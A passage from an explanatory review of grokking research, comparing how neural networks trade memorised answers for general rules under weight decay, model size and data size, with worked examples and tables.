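A further prediction links the losses on two tests after the network has learned to use the context. If the matching circuit has strength *w*, its loss on new items is about $e^{-w}$. On a test of memory, where the target has no match in the sequence, the circuit copies the label of some other item. That label is wrong half the time, and each wrong label gives a loss of about *w*, so the average loss is about *w*/2. For example, a loss of 0.001 on new items should go with a loss of about 3.5 on the memory test. The measured losses followed this relation closely in the runs where the network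 later lost the matching method.

In a random sequence, one label is usually slightly more common, and the target is slightly more likely to have it. This pushes *w* in the right direction before the network can find matches. In the last test, Nguyen and Reddy removed this clue by giving every sequence exactly 50 labels of each kind. Far fewer runs then learned the matching method, and some settled on poorer solutions. The theory predicted more failures but not their exact rate.

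The tests support the model well for this task. They don't show that memory and matching use fully separate weights, because Nguyen and Reddy inferred independence from behaviour. They also don't show whether limited capacity determines the outcome in other networks. With unevenly distributed data, for example, rare items can keep the error signal high for so long that in-context learning always has time to form. The theory covers only two competing solutions, whereas transformers on other tasks can pass through as many as four phases.

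### When competitors share parts

In a related experiment, two solutions were clearly not independent. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). The transformer could copy the label of a matching character in the sequence, or it could use a hybrid method, recalling the character's label and then looking for that label in the sequence. The two methods used nearly the same second layer and differed mainly in the first.

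When the training data allowed only the copying method, the network learned very slowly. Singh and colleagues then gave a new network the second layer from a model that had finished learning the hybrid method, and kept that layer fixed. The new network learned to copy quickly, because it started with a part that was hard to learn from scratch but had already formed under the competing method. But when a network had fully learned the hybrid method before it saw data that allowed both methods, it did not learn to copy.

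A mathematical model shows how two methods of solving a task can help each other early in training and compete later. It represents each method as a product of three parts, two of which are shared, so progress on either method improves the shared parts. The loss multiplies the errors of the two methods, so a small error in one reduces the gradient for the other. An extra term penalises the network for having both of the unshared parts at once.

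Memorising can provide similar help. Lampinen's essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes cases where frequently repeated examples sped up the learning of attention patterns that the network later needed for other examples. If the shared error signal were the only influence, memorising would only delay this learning.

### Why networks usually learn shared signals first

Lampinen argues that a solution that applies to more examples gets more frequent and more consistent updates. The weights of a rule receive gradients from many examples, all pointing in a similar direction, while a weight that stores one answer receives a useful gradient from only one example.

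Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, worked this out exactly for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data splits into independent modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its strength *s* measures how much of the data follows that link. In a network with one hidden layer, a mode stays near its small starting value ε and then rises sharply at about

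$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon}-1\right)$$

where τ sets the unit of time. Strong modes therefore come first. The slow start has the same cause as in the illustration, since each mode's strength in the network is a product of weights in two layers.

Random labels have no common pattern, so they spread the same total variation over many weak modes. Suppose a single shared signal has strength 10. Spreading its variation equally over 100 modes gives each a strength of 1, because the squares of the strengths must add up to the same total. With ε = 0.001, the shared signal appears at $t=0.46\tau$ and the 100 weak modes at about $3.5\tau$, more than seven times as late. Lampinen and Ganguli used this argument to explain why networks reduce their error more slowly on random labels than on real ones.

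Each mode in this theory has its own error signal, because the theory uses squared error and inputs that are uncorrelated with each other. The modes therefore do not compete, and their strengths alone determine the order in which they are learned. In a classifier like those above, strength and competition both affect learning. A strong shared signal is learned early, and it then leaves less error for everything else.

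The bias towards shared solutions also appears when different tasks can use the same weights. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied linear networks with switches that control which pathways are active. The networks had to pass information from any of *M* inputs to any of *M* outputs. All $M^2$ routes could go through one shared middle section, or each could have its own. A middle section shared by *P* routes learns at a rate proportional to *P*, and the layers around it learn at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{P}$. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a fully shared middle section therefore learns 100 times as fast as separate ones, and the layers around it learn 10 times as fast. As a result, the shared solution dominates, and it also works on routes that were missing from training.

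Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed the same kind of mechanism for language models in a 2026 workshop paper, *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*. They suggested that training finds gradients that many examples share, and that these lead to shared solutions that generalise. They studied how circuits emerge in language models and concluded that this hypothesis could explain the process.

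### When the order fails

In Lampinen and Ganguli's theory, a network learns noise instead of a shared signal when the signal is below a certain strength, because the signal then leaves no trace among the leading modes of the training data. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the threshold is about 0.84 times the noise level. Training on a related task with a stronger signal can make the weak one learnable. Non-linear networks keep less closely to the order of learning signal before noise, and they began to overfit earlier in the simulations. Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that noise can become attached to a strong signal that the network has already learned.

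Sharing needs enough overlap between tasks. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, the shared solution dominated reliably only when training covered about 40% of the routes. With fewer routes, the networks did well on those they had seen but poorly on the rest. The same threshold appeared when the researchers replaced the artificial data with transformed images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The researchers set the switches by hand in all these networks, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary network would find the same pathways.

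The size of the initial weights also affects which solution a network learns. If they are large, a network can fit the training data using the random features it starts with and hardly change its internal structure. Saxe and colleagues found that such networks reached zero training error but failed on new routes. Networks with small initial weights developed shared pathways and performed well on the new routes.

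Kaarel and Dmitry point out that a network can still be slow to learn a rule that applies to every example if the rule has many parts. Some small networks even fit noisy labels before clean ones. How fast a network learns a solution depends on how many examples support it, its starting value, and how many weights have to change together.

### Does gradient descent build rules out of memorised answers?

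Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, an essay on an online forum for AI safety research, suggested that the rule could grow out of the memory rather than being a separate competitor from the start. Pope calls a circuit general if it gives correct answers on many training examples, even if it has only memorised them. Suppose that two circuits each store one answer, and a third stores both. Two examples strengthen the third circuit, but only one strengthens each of the others, while training on unrelated examples tends to damage all three. The combined circuit should therefore last longer.

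Pope proposed that small circuits repeatedly merge into larger ones until the only way to cover more examples is to represent the rule itself. For multiplication modulo *p*, a partial circuit could compute the ordinary product *xy*, which is correct whenever the product is less than *p*. Other circuits could subtract *p*, 2*p* or 3*p* for larger products. A final circuit would work out how many multiples of *p* to subtract and so replace them all. Weight decay would speed this up by weakening the small circuits faster.

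Pope's main evidence was the learning curves of networks that grokked. Test accuracy took about three quarters of the training run to rise, which seemed too slow if the network had suddenly discovered a complete rule. In a replication, test loss began to fall at about step 13,000, about 10,000 steps before the lowest training losses began to fall. Pope also interpreted brief spikes in the loss as circuits merging, but could not explain why merging would raise the loss.

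Pope had criticised an explanation of grokking by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah replied that a slow rise was not evidence against a sudden discovery. Once a network has memorised its training data, the gradients are very small, so even if it then finds the complete rule, it can strengthen that rule only slowly. The memory and the rule share one error signal, which is only 0.05 if the memory already gives the correct answers a probability of 0.95. Shah also argued that the memory must be imperfect, because probabilities of practically 1 would leave almost no gradient to change the network.

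Shah thought merging probably described most networks, including language models, and produced their smooth learning curves. But he thought grokking occurs when a task has no useful steps between memorised answers and the full rule.

He suggested that if small gradients cause the delay, increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, should speed up grokking once it has begun. Tom Lieberum tested this on modular addition. With a tenfold increase, the rise in test accuracy took about 150 steps instead of 1,700, but a hundredfold increase ruined accuracy. The test set may also have been too easy, since it could contain *y* + *x* when the training set contained *x* + *y*.

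Further runs were inconclusive. For compositions of permutations, a higher learning rate never helped. For modular division, a fivefold learning rate worked well when used from the start of training, but destroyed the network's progress when Lieberum introduced it at the start of grokking. In Pope's runs, a tenfold increase after 1,000 steps prevented full generalisation, while a fiftyfold increase made it faster. In both runs, training accuracy first fell to the level of test accuracy. Shah accepted that the results were evidence against his prediction.

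This was a poor test of either theory, because a higher learning rate also disturbs what the network has memorised. The optimiser complicates the test too, because Adam, a common choice in such experiments, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels much of a general decline in the gradients. Kaarel and Dmitry report that Adam favoured generalisation over memorising more than plain gradient descent on small batches did, though they attribute this to noise in the training steps.

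Pope proposed more direct tests of whether circuits merge. If they do, a few neurons should become important for more and more answers as training goes on, and deleting the most important neurons should do increasing damage. Pope acknowledged that these results would not prove the proposed cause, because a rule that grew separately from the memory would have the same effect. The waves in He and colleagues' network did grow separately, but that network was trained on every possible sum, so it did not have to move from stored answers to a rule. Singh and colleagues' shared second layer shows that one method can use parts built for another, which is weaker than Pope's claim that memorised answers merge into a rule.

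## How weight decay replaces memorisation with a rule

If a rule and a memorised solution produce the same logits on the training data, they have the same training loss. Weight decay can still favour one over the other, because the two circuits may need weights of very different sizes to produce those logits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network groks when the rule is slower to learn than the memorised solution but needs smaller weights.

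### The same logits from smaller weights

The norm of a set of weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Training with weight decay minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\ln p_i+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *D* is the number of training examples, $p_i$ is the probability of the correct answer to example *i*, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once the network answers every training example correctly, scaling up all its logits always lowers the first term, because it raises every $p_i$. But larger logits usually need larger weights, which raise the second term. Training settles where these two effects balance.

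Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Suppose a memory and a rule give the same logits on the training data, and the rule is more efficient. Shifting a little strength from the memory to the rule then leaves the training loss unchanged and lowers the weight decay penalty. Gradient descent can continue this shift long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Test accuracy rises as a side effect, because only the rule answers unseen questions correctly.

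Efficiency explains why the rule replaces memorisation, but this happens late only if the network also learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule. To check that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables whose strengths could change in training. The "rule" table was right on all questions, while the "memory" table was right on training questions and confidently wrong on test questions. Each table's strength was a product of two numbers, and a tiny starting value made the rule table's strength grow slowly.

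When the rule table needed half the norm of the memory table, it began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then displaced the memory table, while the total norm fell. When the rule table needed twice the norm, it never grew. When both tables started with the same values, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it applies to real networks only if they meet its conditions.

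### Why memorising costs more as the data grow

If the network already predicts the answer to a new training example, the same weights still fit the data. If it doesn't, the weights have to change, and on average the new solution needs a larger norm. A rule predicts every new example, so the norm it needs doesn't grow with the training set. The norm needed for memorisation keeps growing because the network has to store almost every new example.

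With a handful of examples, memorising should require a smaller weight norm than a rule does. The two norms should therefore cross at some number of examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$.

A simple model shows how the crossing works. Let the memory use separate weights for each example, with a squared norm of *m* for each answer it gives a logit of 1. Storing *D* answers at that strength costs *mD*. Let the rule cost *r* to give every correct answer a logit of 1. The costs are equal when

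$$D_{\text{crit}}=\frac{r}{m}$$

If each circuit's logits are proportional to its weights, a memory that contributes *a* and a rule that contributes *g* have a total squared norm of $mDa^2+rg^2$. For a fixed total logit $a+g$, this is smallest when $mDa=rg$, so

$$\frac{g}{a}=\frac{mD}{r}=\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}$$

The table uses invented numbers: *m* = 2, *r* = 600 and a total logit of 10. The critical dataset size is then 300.

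| Training examples | Memory's cost at logit 1 | Rule's cost at logit 1 | Memory's logit | Rule's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 600 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 600 | 600 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 600 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

Suppose that on an unseen question the memory's whole logit goes to one wrong answer. The network is then right only if the rule's logit is larger, which happens above 300 examples. A gradual shift in the relative size of the two logits therefore produces a sudden change in test accuracy. Their ratio doesn't depend on α, the strength of weight decay, so stronger weight decay shrinks both logits without moving the threshold.

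In this model both circuits always survive, because the weight-decay penalty on each rises with the square of its logit, so splitting the work between them lowers the total penalty. Deeper networks may not keep both. In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs by $2^{\kappa}$, so large logits need relatively little extra weight. Varma and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, only the most efficient circuit keeps any strength if κ is 2 or more, while every circuit keeps some if κ is below 2. They treated κ as an adjustable number, not as the actual depth of a transformer, and left the question of which case occurs to experiments.

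### Measuring the costs

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible questions. To measure how large the weights must be for memorising alone, they trained networks on random labels. To measure the same for the rule alone, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which waves made up more than 95% of the logits by norm. They repeated this with different amounts of data and weight decay.

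For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store. The norm of the rule-based networks did not depend on the amount of data. Both results match the theory, although networks with different random initial weights varied widely, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some rule-based ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that the norm a rule-based network needs may depend on which wave frequencies it uses.

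### Ungrokking

If the dataset determines which circuit needs smaller weights, shrinking the dataset should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. With a small enough subset, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they named ungrokking.

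Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A conflict between old and new data cannot explain the loss here, because the networks trained only on the remaining examples, all of which they had already answered correctly using the rule.

Two details of the result support the theory more strongly than the loss of generalisation itself. Final test accuracy dropped sharply over a narrow range of subset sizes, as it should if memorisation and the rule need equally large weights somewhere in that range. The curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided. A vaguer theory, in which weight decay merely encourages simple solutions, would not have predicted this. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on other modular operations and on permutations, and for most of these tasks the drop again came at the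 same size regardless of the strength of weight decay.

### Semi-grokking and the limits of a single threshold

Near the critical size, the memory and the rule should be about equally strong, if both survive. A network might then generalise late and only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. This outcome was consistent with the theory but did not follow from it.

Semi-grokking proved hard to produce because grokking takes far longer as the dataset shrinks, and small differences between the circuits' strengths greatly change accuracy. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended in semi-grokking. One of these reached 83% test accuracy.

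In many other runs the partial success was temporary. A network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule that took longer to learn. If so, the strength of a rule depends on which version training has found so far, as well as on the amount of data.

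A network's history also matters. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. The outcome therefore doesn't depend only on which solution has the lowest training loss. Varma and colleagues found that the networks that began with the rule always finished with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the latter had not found the best available solution. They call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept.

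### The rule grows before test accuracy does

Test accuracy is nearly flat for most of the delay, but the rule is forming during that time. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They worked out the wave-based rule in a transformer that had grokked modular addition, which let them follow the rule separately from the rest of the network. The rule formed gradually, long after training accuracy had become perfect. The network later removed the wrong scores that the memory was still adding on unseen questions.

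Varma and colleagues used a similar filter to track one of their own training runs. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm peaked. Over the next 1,300 steps the norm fell, yet the logits from both the rule and the memory rose. Both circuits were therefore becoming more efficient, perhaps because training was removing weights that neither needed. By step 1,500 the rule contributed more to the correct answers than the memory did, but test loss did not start to fall until about step 3,500. The network generalised well by step 6,000.

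These figures depend on how the researchers separated the circuits. They attributed the part of the logits that matched the waves to the rule, and the rest to the memory. On training questions both circuits favour the correct answer, so this filter counts some of the memory's contribution as the rule's. The order of events is more reliable than the exact step at which the rule overtook the memory.

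### A few neurons take over

A takeover can also be visible in individual neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks of 1,000 ReLU neurons on a parity task. Each input was a string of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three mattered.

To find out how many neurons controlled the answers, the researchers removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest input weights, for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. After grokking, six neurons were enough in three of the five trained networks, and eight were enough in the other two.

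These neuron counts suggest how the networks might compute the rule. Three numbers that are each +1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can each recognise one combination, and the last layer can add up their outputs. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. A version with four exists too, but none of the networks seemed to use it. The researchers inferred the method from the number of neurons and did not check what each one computed.

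The neurons that later carried the rule had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before grokking. Their norm then grew rapidly, while that of most other neurons shrank towards zero. The neurons that had been most active while the network memorised were largely different from those that carried the rule. At least for parity, this counts against Pope's idea that rules grow out of merged memories.

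This experiment used the hinge loss, which makes the role of weight decay easy to see because the loss is zero for any example that the network answers correctly by a fixed margin. Once all the training examples pass that margin, only weight decay still changes the weights. The network became sparse just as it reached this point. The neuron counts and the efficiency theory therefore describe the same process. The theory explains why strength moves to the rule, and the counts show where it goes.

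Merrill and colleagues also found that the early solution is not always pure memorisation. A transformer learning modular addition scored above chance on unseen questions well before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test questions whose reversed form, such as *y* + *x* for *x* + *y*, was in the training set. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero. The network had apparently learned that order does not matter in addition before it learned how to add. Varma and colleagues count such a solution as memorisation, but their explanation of the sharp jump assumes that there are no useful circuits between memorisation and the rule, and addition does not quite fit that assumption.

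### What makes the rule slow

The efficiency theory assumes that the rule grows slowly but doesn't explain why. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) proposed a cause in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. They studied networks trained with squared error and weight decay, and found that weight decay prevents the error from reaching zero after the network has fitted the training data. The small remaining error slowly reshapes the network's features.

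Their mathematics splits the correct outputs into independent components. For each one, a number Λ measures how easily training can change the network's output in that direction. While Λ stays fixed, the share of the component that a two-layer network without constant terms fails to fit settles at

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay, scaled to match the loss. With λ = 0.01, for example, a component with Λ = 2 keeps an error of 1%, and one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50%. The features that a network uses to memorise modular addition represent the waves only weakly, so the waves keep a large share of their error.

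Under some simplifying assumptions, the remaining error makes Λ grow for the components that belong to the task, while weight decay, with coefficient λ, shrinks it. When λ is small, the error and the shrinking are both roughly proportional to λ. The changes after the initial fit therefore happen at a speed set by λ and the learning rate η. The delay should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), so halving the weight decay should double the delay.

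Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Among the networks that grokked, the time at which test accuracy first reached 10% followed the predicted scaling. In a set of transformers, the time to reach 80% also followed this scaling, although transformers violate one of the mathematical assumptions.

The timing alone cannot confirm the mechanism. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that ridge regression, a linear method whose features never change, can also grok when gradient descent trains it with weight decay. Other linear models have the same 1/(ηλ) delay. Better evidence comes from a network that Pracher and colleagues trained on addition modulo 97. Wave patterns in its features kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time.

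This work mostly extends the efficiency theory, but it limits the claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the final result. Very strong weight decay kept the rule too weak to generalise, and with even stronger weight decay the networks could not fit the training data. Varma and colleagues' threshold can be independent of weight decay only within a range of strengths where the network can sustain both circuits.

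### Slow features and a fast last layer

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divided networks differently, treating the last layer as the readout and everything before it as the representation. They attributed grokking to the readout adapting quickly to the training examples while the representation improves more slowly.

They measured how well organised the network's features were by projecting them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The better organised the features are, the fewer dimensions the network needs to keep examples with different answers apart. In modular addition, permutations and parity, the number of dimensions needed fell substantially before test accuracy began to rise. Between about 20% and 80% of the total fall came before that point on training examples, and between about 5% and 50% on test examples.

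Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network first fits the data with almost fixed features, which researchers call lazy training, and groks when it switches to learning new ones. Chou and colleagues found no such switch, which conflicts with a strict reading of this explanation. Pracher and colleagues also assume nearly fixed features during the initial fit, which can only be an approximation if features improve from the start.

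Chou and colleagues found no similar conflict with the idea of competing circuits. A circuit for a rule includes parts of both the representation and the readout, so dividing the network into those two parts, as they do, does not separate rule from memory. Gradual improvement in the representation is also to be expected if the rule forms during the plateau, as Nanda and colleagues found.

To test the readout, they measured how well the features, as read by the last layer, grouped examples by answer. Before grokking, the grouping was much better for training examples than for test examples, and the gap closed as test accuracy rose. The gap was much smaller in networks that did not grok. But those networks also differed in other ways, such as the learning rate or the amount of training data, so the comparison does not prove that the readout causes the delay. The measurements also do not show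 what drives the representation to improve. All the networks that grokked used weight decay, so the experiments could not separate the effects of weight decay and ordinary gradient descent.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, yet the network generalised. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. That would explain why grokking is slower and harder to produce without weight decay. Other researchers have proved such tendencies in simpler settings, but Varma and colleagues did not test whether one is strong enough to explain this result.

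In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Guessing among ten digits would give only 10%, although the abstract describes the fall as a collapse to chance. Adding a little weight decay largely prevented it.

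This is not ungrokking, because the training set stayed the same. It partly fits the efficiency theory, in that without weight decay nothing directly stops inefficient memorising weights from growing. When Prakash and Martin shuffled each layer's weights, they found patterns that only a few abnormally large weights could produce. The patterns were absent at peak accuracy and appeared with the collapse. The strongest pattern in the first layer had also come to resemble a handwritten 8, which suggests that the network was storing particular images. There were fewer of these patterns with weight decay, but some remained, so their presence alone does not cause a large fall in accuracy. The experiment does not show why the weights grew. Pearce and colleagues also used no weight decay for their network that began to generalise and then switched to memorising.

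The training recipe weakens the MNIST result. To delay generalisation, Prakash and Martin multiplied the initial weights by eight, following an approach from *Omnigrok*. Chou and colleagues examined a similar setup, with weights multiplied by six and the same number of images. They fitted new last layers to the network's features and found that the features were getting worse before test accuracy rose. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. They concluded that this form of grokking was an artefact of the recipe. Varma and colleagues instead think it fits their theory, in which the large initial weights make the rule slow to learn. The measurements of the features favour Chou and colleagues' interpretation. A late collapse in such a network is weak evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

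Prakash and Martin also found a collapse in modular addition, where grokking is undisputed, with average test accuracy falling from 97% to 68%. Their measurements suggest that the rule was still there, although they describe the collapse as catastrophic forgetting. In one network whose test accuracy had fallen from 100% to 60%, the correct answer still had the highest logit on average. The average logits also followed the same three wave frequencies as before, and the strongest had about 48 times its earlier power. Memorised answers would have spread their effect over all frequencies. It is more likely that other, irregular contributions to the logits had grown even faster than the rule's and outweighed it on many unseen questions.

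The paper does not state whether this network had weight decay. If it had none, the efficiency theory does not cover the collapse. If it had some, the theory has a serious problem, because the network moved away from a solution that should have been more efficient. In Varma and colleagues' run with 1,532 examples, which did use weight decay, test loss began to rise again long after the network had fully generalised, and this is also unexplained.

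## How model size and data size decide which solution comes first

Weight decay can explain why a rule eventually replaces memorised answers, but not how large a network must be before it memorises first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) treated this as a question of which solution a network learns faster. They compared how long small transformers took to memorise random labels with how long they took to learn modular division. The smaller networks learned the rule without delay, even though many of them had enough room to memorise everything, while the larger ones memorised first.

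### How many bits a network can store

Capacity is the amount of arbitrary information, in bits, that a network can store in its weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it in *How much do language models memorize?* by training language models on random sequences. These sequences have no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

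Song and Ye adapted this method to labels. If there are *V* possible labels, a random one contains $\log_2 V$ bits. When the network gives the correct label of example *i* a probability of $p_i$, the total it has stored is

$$M=\sum_i\left(\log_2 V+\log_2 p_i\right)$$

For arithmetic modulo 113, *V* is 115 (the 113 numbers and two symbols), so each label contains 6.85 bits. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 has stored 5.85 of those bits, and one that guesses uniformly has stored none. A network's capacity is the highest total number of bits it stores on a dataset of any size. In six small transformers, capacity grew by about 0.785 bits with each additional parameter.

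This is less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure. Both numbers measure what a particular training procedure achieves, not the most the weights could hold. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off activations, and both probably made memorising harder. The largest network in their capacity measurement had only about 21,000 parameters, so applying their figure to much larger networks assumes that the trend continues.

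### How long memorising takes

In modular division, the answer to *a*/*b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. With a prime *p* there are *p*(*p* − 1) questions, and Song and Ye trained on half of them. For *p* = 113, the training set has 6,328 labels, or about 43,300 bits. They estimate that a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store these labels.

To time memorising alone, they gave networks the same number of examples with random inputs and labels. They recorded the first epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, in which training accuracy reached 99%. The times for different networks and datasets fell close to a single curve when plotted against *f*, the dataset's bits divided by the network's capacity:

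$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12.07\,e^{11.1f}$$

The fit covers values of *f* from 0.018 to 0.513. For *p* = 113 it gives the following times.

| Parameters | Share of capacity needed, *f* | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.50 | 3,200 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 259 |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 22 |

Halving the share of capacity from 0.50 to about 0.25 saves thousands of epochs, but halving it again saves far fewer. Larger language models also memorise faster.

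Song and Ye suggest that the steep rise comes from interference between examples that share weights. Suppose a network has stored *n* examples and now tries to learn another. If protecting each stored example blocks *c* of the *P* directions in which the weights can move, it leaves on average a fraction $1-c/P$ of the attempted update, measured by its squared length. After *n* such losses the fraction is

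$$\left(1-\frac{c}{P}\right)^n\approx e^{-nc/P}$$

Progress therefore slows exponentially as the number of examples per parameter rises. Setting *c* to the number of labels minus one gives exponents of 11.6 to 15.4, close to the fitted 11.1. But Song and Ye chose this value of *c* after seeing the fit, and they did not measure how many directions a stored example blocks.

### Why spare capacity is not enough

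The time to learn the rule, $T_{\text{gen}}$, is the first epoch in which accuracy on unseen questions reaches 99%. It also falls as networks grow, but at first less steeply than the time to memorise. For a fixed dataset, this produces three regimes. The smallest networks underfit, learning neither the training answers nor the rule within the training budget. Somewhat larger networks generalise immediately, because they learn the rule before they finish memorising. Above a certain size, networks memorise faster than they learn the rule, so they grok.

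The boundary between the last two regimes lies well above the size at which a network can store all the labels. For *p* = 107, about 49,000 parameters should be enough to store them. Yet at least one of ten networks with 137,000 parameters generalised without delay. With 145,000 parameters, all ten memorised first.

A network with enough capacity has weights that would store every answer, but training still has to find them, which is slow when the answers would fill much of the network. Both solutions are trained by the same error. If the network learns the rule in the meantime, the rule fits the training examples and removes most of the error that would have driven further memorising. Nguyen and Reddy's networks likewise learned to use the context although they had room to memorise the labels.

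Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, even one epoch, which here is about a dozen training steps. In the example with 145,000 parameters, the shortest delay was one epoch, and at 212,000 parameters it was five. These delays are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of steps in Power and colleagues' best-known run, so the experiments mainly test which solution comes first, not what causes a very long plateau.

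Grokking was consistent at a given size if all ten runs had a delay. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the two measured times crossed, and was typically 32% smaller. The crossing predicted the start of consistent grokking better than the capacity estimate did. However, the crossing and the start are not fully independent, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same accuracy curves.

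The memorisation time also depends on how it is measured. Song and Ye scored training accuracy with dropout switched on. Switching it off made the measured times two to fourteen times shorter, which would move the crossing to smaller networks. For modular addition and multiplication, the crossing still ranked the primes well, but it overestimated the size at which grokking starts by a factor of about 2.4 and was no better than the capacity estimate. When they varied the number of layers, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only two of 25 cases.

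### A predicted end to consistent grokking

In Song and Ye's fitted law for the time to learn the rule, $T_{\text{gen}}$ is proportional to $P^{-1.11}$, so doubling the network's size cuts the time by slightly more than half. The memorisation time cannot keep falling like this, because $e^{11.1f}$ approaches 1 as *f* approaches zero. Under the fitted laws, very large networks therefore once again learn the rule faster than they memorise. The curves for the two times cross twice, and networks should grok consistently only at sizes between the crossings.

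A larger prime means more labels to memorise, which brings the crossings closer together. Song and Ye calculated that they merge at *p* ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. For larger primes, no network of any size should grok consistently.

This calculation uses a second fit, $T_{\text{mem}}\approx 2.94\,e^{15.5f}$, based only on cases with *f* above 0.22. For *p* = 113, it puts the lower crossing at about 240,000 parameters, where memorising and learning the rule each take about 100 epochs. But the crossings merge at *f* ≈ 0.07, far outside the range of the fit. The first memorisation law would put the limit at about 117, although networks grokked consistently at 139. The trend is therefore more credible than the estimated limit of 168.

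Tests at larger primes partly support this prediction. Song and Ye trained networks with between about 100,000 and 10 million parameters at 197 and 199, with ten runs at each size. No size produced a delay in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199, but five sizes did at 173, 181 and 191, which are also beyond the predicted limit. Grokking still occurred at 197, where eight of ten networks with 3.3 million parameters memorised first, by an epoch or two. Direct measurements at 197 also suggested a crossing at about 12 million parameters, whereas the fitted laws give none.

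Changing the amount of data gave clearer support. Fewer training questions are quicker to memorise, so reducing their share should bring grokking back. This happened at *p* = 197, where consistent grokking, now judged on five runs per size, began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the questions, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%.

Song and Ye acknowledge that ten primes are a small sample and that the constants must be measured again for every training recipe. Their theory also does not yield the measured exponents for learning the rule. $T_{\text{gen}}$ does not purely measure how fast a network learns the rule, because the network may be memorising at the same time.

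### An earlier map based on capacity and efficiency

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had mapped model size and data size differently, with two boundaries. One is the model's capacity, which rises with its size. The other is the critical dataset size from Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory, above which the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 113, this critical size fell as networks grew. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000.

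| Size of the training set | Name of the regime | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Above capacity | Progression | Memorises some examples, then learns at least part of the rule, which raises training and test accuracy |
| Below capacity and below the critical size | Ungrokking | Memorises everything and stays there |
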